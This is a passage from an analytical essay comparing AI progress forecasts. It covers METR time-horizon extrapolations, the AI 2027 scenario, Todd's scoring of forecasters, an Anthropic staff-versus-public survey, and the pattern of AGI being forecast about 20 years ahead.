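The best 80% horizon in May 2026 was about three hours. If a working year has 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 667, which takes about 9.4 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that is 37 or 38 months, so the system arrives in mid-2029. With seven months, it takes almost five and a half years. Until April 2026, Kokotajlo had required a horizon of three years instead of one, so the table gives both:

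| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | Early 2030 | Autumn 2032 |

The required horizon is mostly a guess, and Kokotajlo reduced his because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. But tripling the required horizon delays the date by only six to 11 months, while changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays it by more than two years.

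If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it still wouldn't reach the needed level by mid-2028, his median date. To get there in time from May 2026, it would have to double every 2.8 months on average. His forecast therefore depends on growth speeding up, partly because AI helps with AI research.

### Doubts about the trend

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and about seven of the 9.4 doublings in the example lie beyond that length. Long tasks also involve different difficulties, which a test made of short, tidy tasks may miss. A year-long software project requires adapting to changing requirements, working with colleagues and making decisions whose consequences appear months later.

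Another objection is that METR's best-known figures use a 50% success rate. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He was right at the 50% level, since METR had measured about 12 hours for a model released in February. At the 80% level, the best result was about three hours in May. An employer who wanted dependable work would care more about the 80% figure, and might require a 99% success rate.

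Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast dates less than one might expect. The Mythos preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If that ratio stays near five, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or about nine months later if horizons double every four months. Kokotajlo and colleagues already use the 80% horizon to forecast the automated coder. Requiring 99% success could add a much longer delay, but METR's tasks can't measure such high reliability well.

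Sarma and colleagues note that trend extrapolation can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A shortage of training data could cause a plateau, since developers may use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers could also train systems to do well on the kinds of task METR uses, which would make the time horizon rise faster than general ability.

The most important doubt about *AI 2027* is whether AI will speed up its own research enough. Suppose programming takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if programming took no time, research would only go twice as fast until AI could also choose experiments, interpret results and make do with limited computing power. According to Sarma and colleagues, the results of models of AI-driven research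 depend largely on how fast this automation happens and how far it can go, both of which are highly uncertain. Some sceptics also think current systems can't invent the new methods they would need to become generally intelligent.

Some critics have expressed this doubt as testable predictions. In 2025, Taylor G. Lunt predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027, and rejected the scenario's claim that by July 2027 people could make games of 2025 quality in a month. Matthew Barnett expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029, but doesn't expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then. If he is right, the accuracy of the scenario's early predictions will be poor evidence for the rapid acceleration it predicts later.

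### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

He supports the first part of this ranking with forecasts from LEAP, whose panel he joined in August 2025. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

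Todd also scored five formal forecasts of his own. Three results were inside his intervals or on course to be, and two were far above them:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
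| Work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Probably lower |

He gives two main reasons for the misses. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread benchmark curves. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

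LEAP is good for comparing experts with superforecasters, but the ranking doesn't hold on every question. For the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, the two groups' medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Several of the other measures depend on language models, so they aren't independent tests. Todd's five forecasts don't include vision or robotics, where progress has been slower and cautious forecasters might have done better.

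His conclusion about company leaders is weaker because they didn't answer LEAP's questions and many of their statements have no clear criterion. The rule of thumb also suggests that they are more than "slightly too optimistic". Eighteen months is three times as long as six months, so if the same ratio applied, AGI forecast to arrive in two years could take six years.

Todd's conclusion seems to contradict *2025 in AI predictions*, where most of the judged predictions expected too much. The two differ largely because the review collected bold statements by individuals, while Todd relied mainly on numerical answers from panels. Todd is not neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he does report his own worst misses.

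### Where the milestones match

Many comparisons of optimists' forecasts with survey results are misleading because the milestones differ. An automated coder in 2028 is compatible with HLMI in 2042, since software engineering is one occupation and HLMI covers every task, including physical ones.

In mathematics, by contrast, people with very different views forecast nearly the same event, AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem:

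| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Aidan McLau, in 2024 | 60% chance in 2025, by an OpenAI model |
| Todd | 7% chance by December 2027 |
| Median LEAP expert, in 2025 | 60% chance by 2040, including substantial help to people |
| Median AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey | Around 2054 |

Todd believes AI solved one of these problems in September 2026, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, though formal validation could take several years. thezvi reports that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Mathematicians must still confirm that the program states the hypothesis correctly.

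If either result stands, McLau's forecast was less than a year too early, and the surveyed researchers' forecast was almost three decades too late. The LEAP experts' forecast is harder to fault, because a 60% chance by 2040 is consistent with it happening in 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also did well. In 2025 he thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

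Definitions explain only part of the gap between AGI forecasts. In 2025, Lifland's model gave July 2034 for superintelligence with every input set to his median value. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best people at every cognitive task. LEAP's AGI is less demanding, yet the panel's median date is 2050. The time needed to put such a system on sale and convince the panel is unlikely to explain a 16-year gap. Lifland and most of the panel evidently disagree about how fast AI will improve.

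### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of people who build AI with those of the public. In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff, while the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. These percentages are the shares of respondents who expected this, not estimates of its probability.

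Public opinion may be moving quickly. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 44% of the 7,613 adults Morning Consult surveyed in September expected such a discovery by 2030, up five points from the earlier poll. If both polls were simple random samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise.

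Anthropic staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now, and disagree mostly about how fast it will progress. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group think AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expect this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19–40% of the public think AI will never be able to do it, while at most 2% of staff agree.

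Differences in jobs explain some of the gap. On average, Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their current work by 2030, while American workers expect 28%. Many Americans do physical or service work, which AI is less likely to take over soon. But Americans in computing, engineering and science still expect only 33%, and those who use AI regularly expect 40%. Staff also report bigger time savings: 59% say that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use it at work.

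Anthropic's staff may know more, since they see unreleased models and use AI heavily. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, says it is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in applying AI. But the staff also chose to work at a company whose leaders expect powerful AI soon, and the company's value depends on similar expectations. The survey can't show how much their answers reflect knowledge rather than selection or self-interest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the same difficulty with people who attended a conference on human-level AI.

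The staff's answers don't support Anthropic's official forecast either. The company expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027, but its staff were asked about a single discovery by 2030, a much easier milestone. It's also unclear what would settle the question, because Nobel committees often wait decades to recognise a discovery, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, where AI has made its most impressive discoveries so far.

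The survey's economic figures need similar care. The researchers derived median growth rates for 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff from answers about AI's abilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was only 2.5%. The method probably explains at least part of the difference, because few people who answer questions about AI's abilities have worked out what their answers imply for the economy.

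### Is AGI always 20 years away?

Kurzweil was forecasting 24 years ahead, which fits an old pattern. In a 2015 analysis of past predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they made the prediction. Such a date is close enough to be interesting but far enough away that few people will hold the forecaster to it. Sarma and colleagues caution that the finding rests on limited data.

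Recent group forecasts don't show a constant distance:

| Forecast | Made in | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Metaculus, AGI | 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| Metaculus, AGI | Early 2026 | About 2033 | 7 |

The last two AI Impacts dates and LEAP's are inside the 15-to-25-year range. The HLMI date has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, so its current place in the range is probably temporary. If researchers believed that AGI was always 20 years away, the date would have moved one year later every year. The Metaculus forecast has already passed through the range, though the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet.

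Many individual forecasters now expect human-level AI or AGI in much less than 15 years, including some who doubt that current methods are enough. In 2024 the AI scientist Yann LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. In 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that AGI was about ten years away.

The dates in short-term forecasts can also keep shifting. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would surpass any single human in 2025, and in 2025 that superintelligence would arrive by 2026. The *AI 2027* group's dates have moved in both directions. In April 2025, its median forecast for a superhuman coder was about 2028. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median for the similar automated coder was late 2029, which he later changed to mid-2028.
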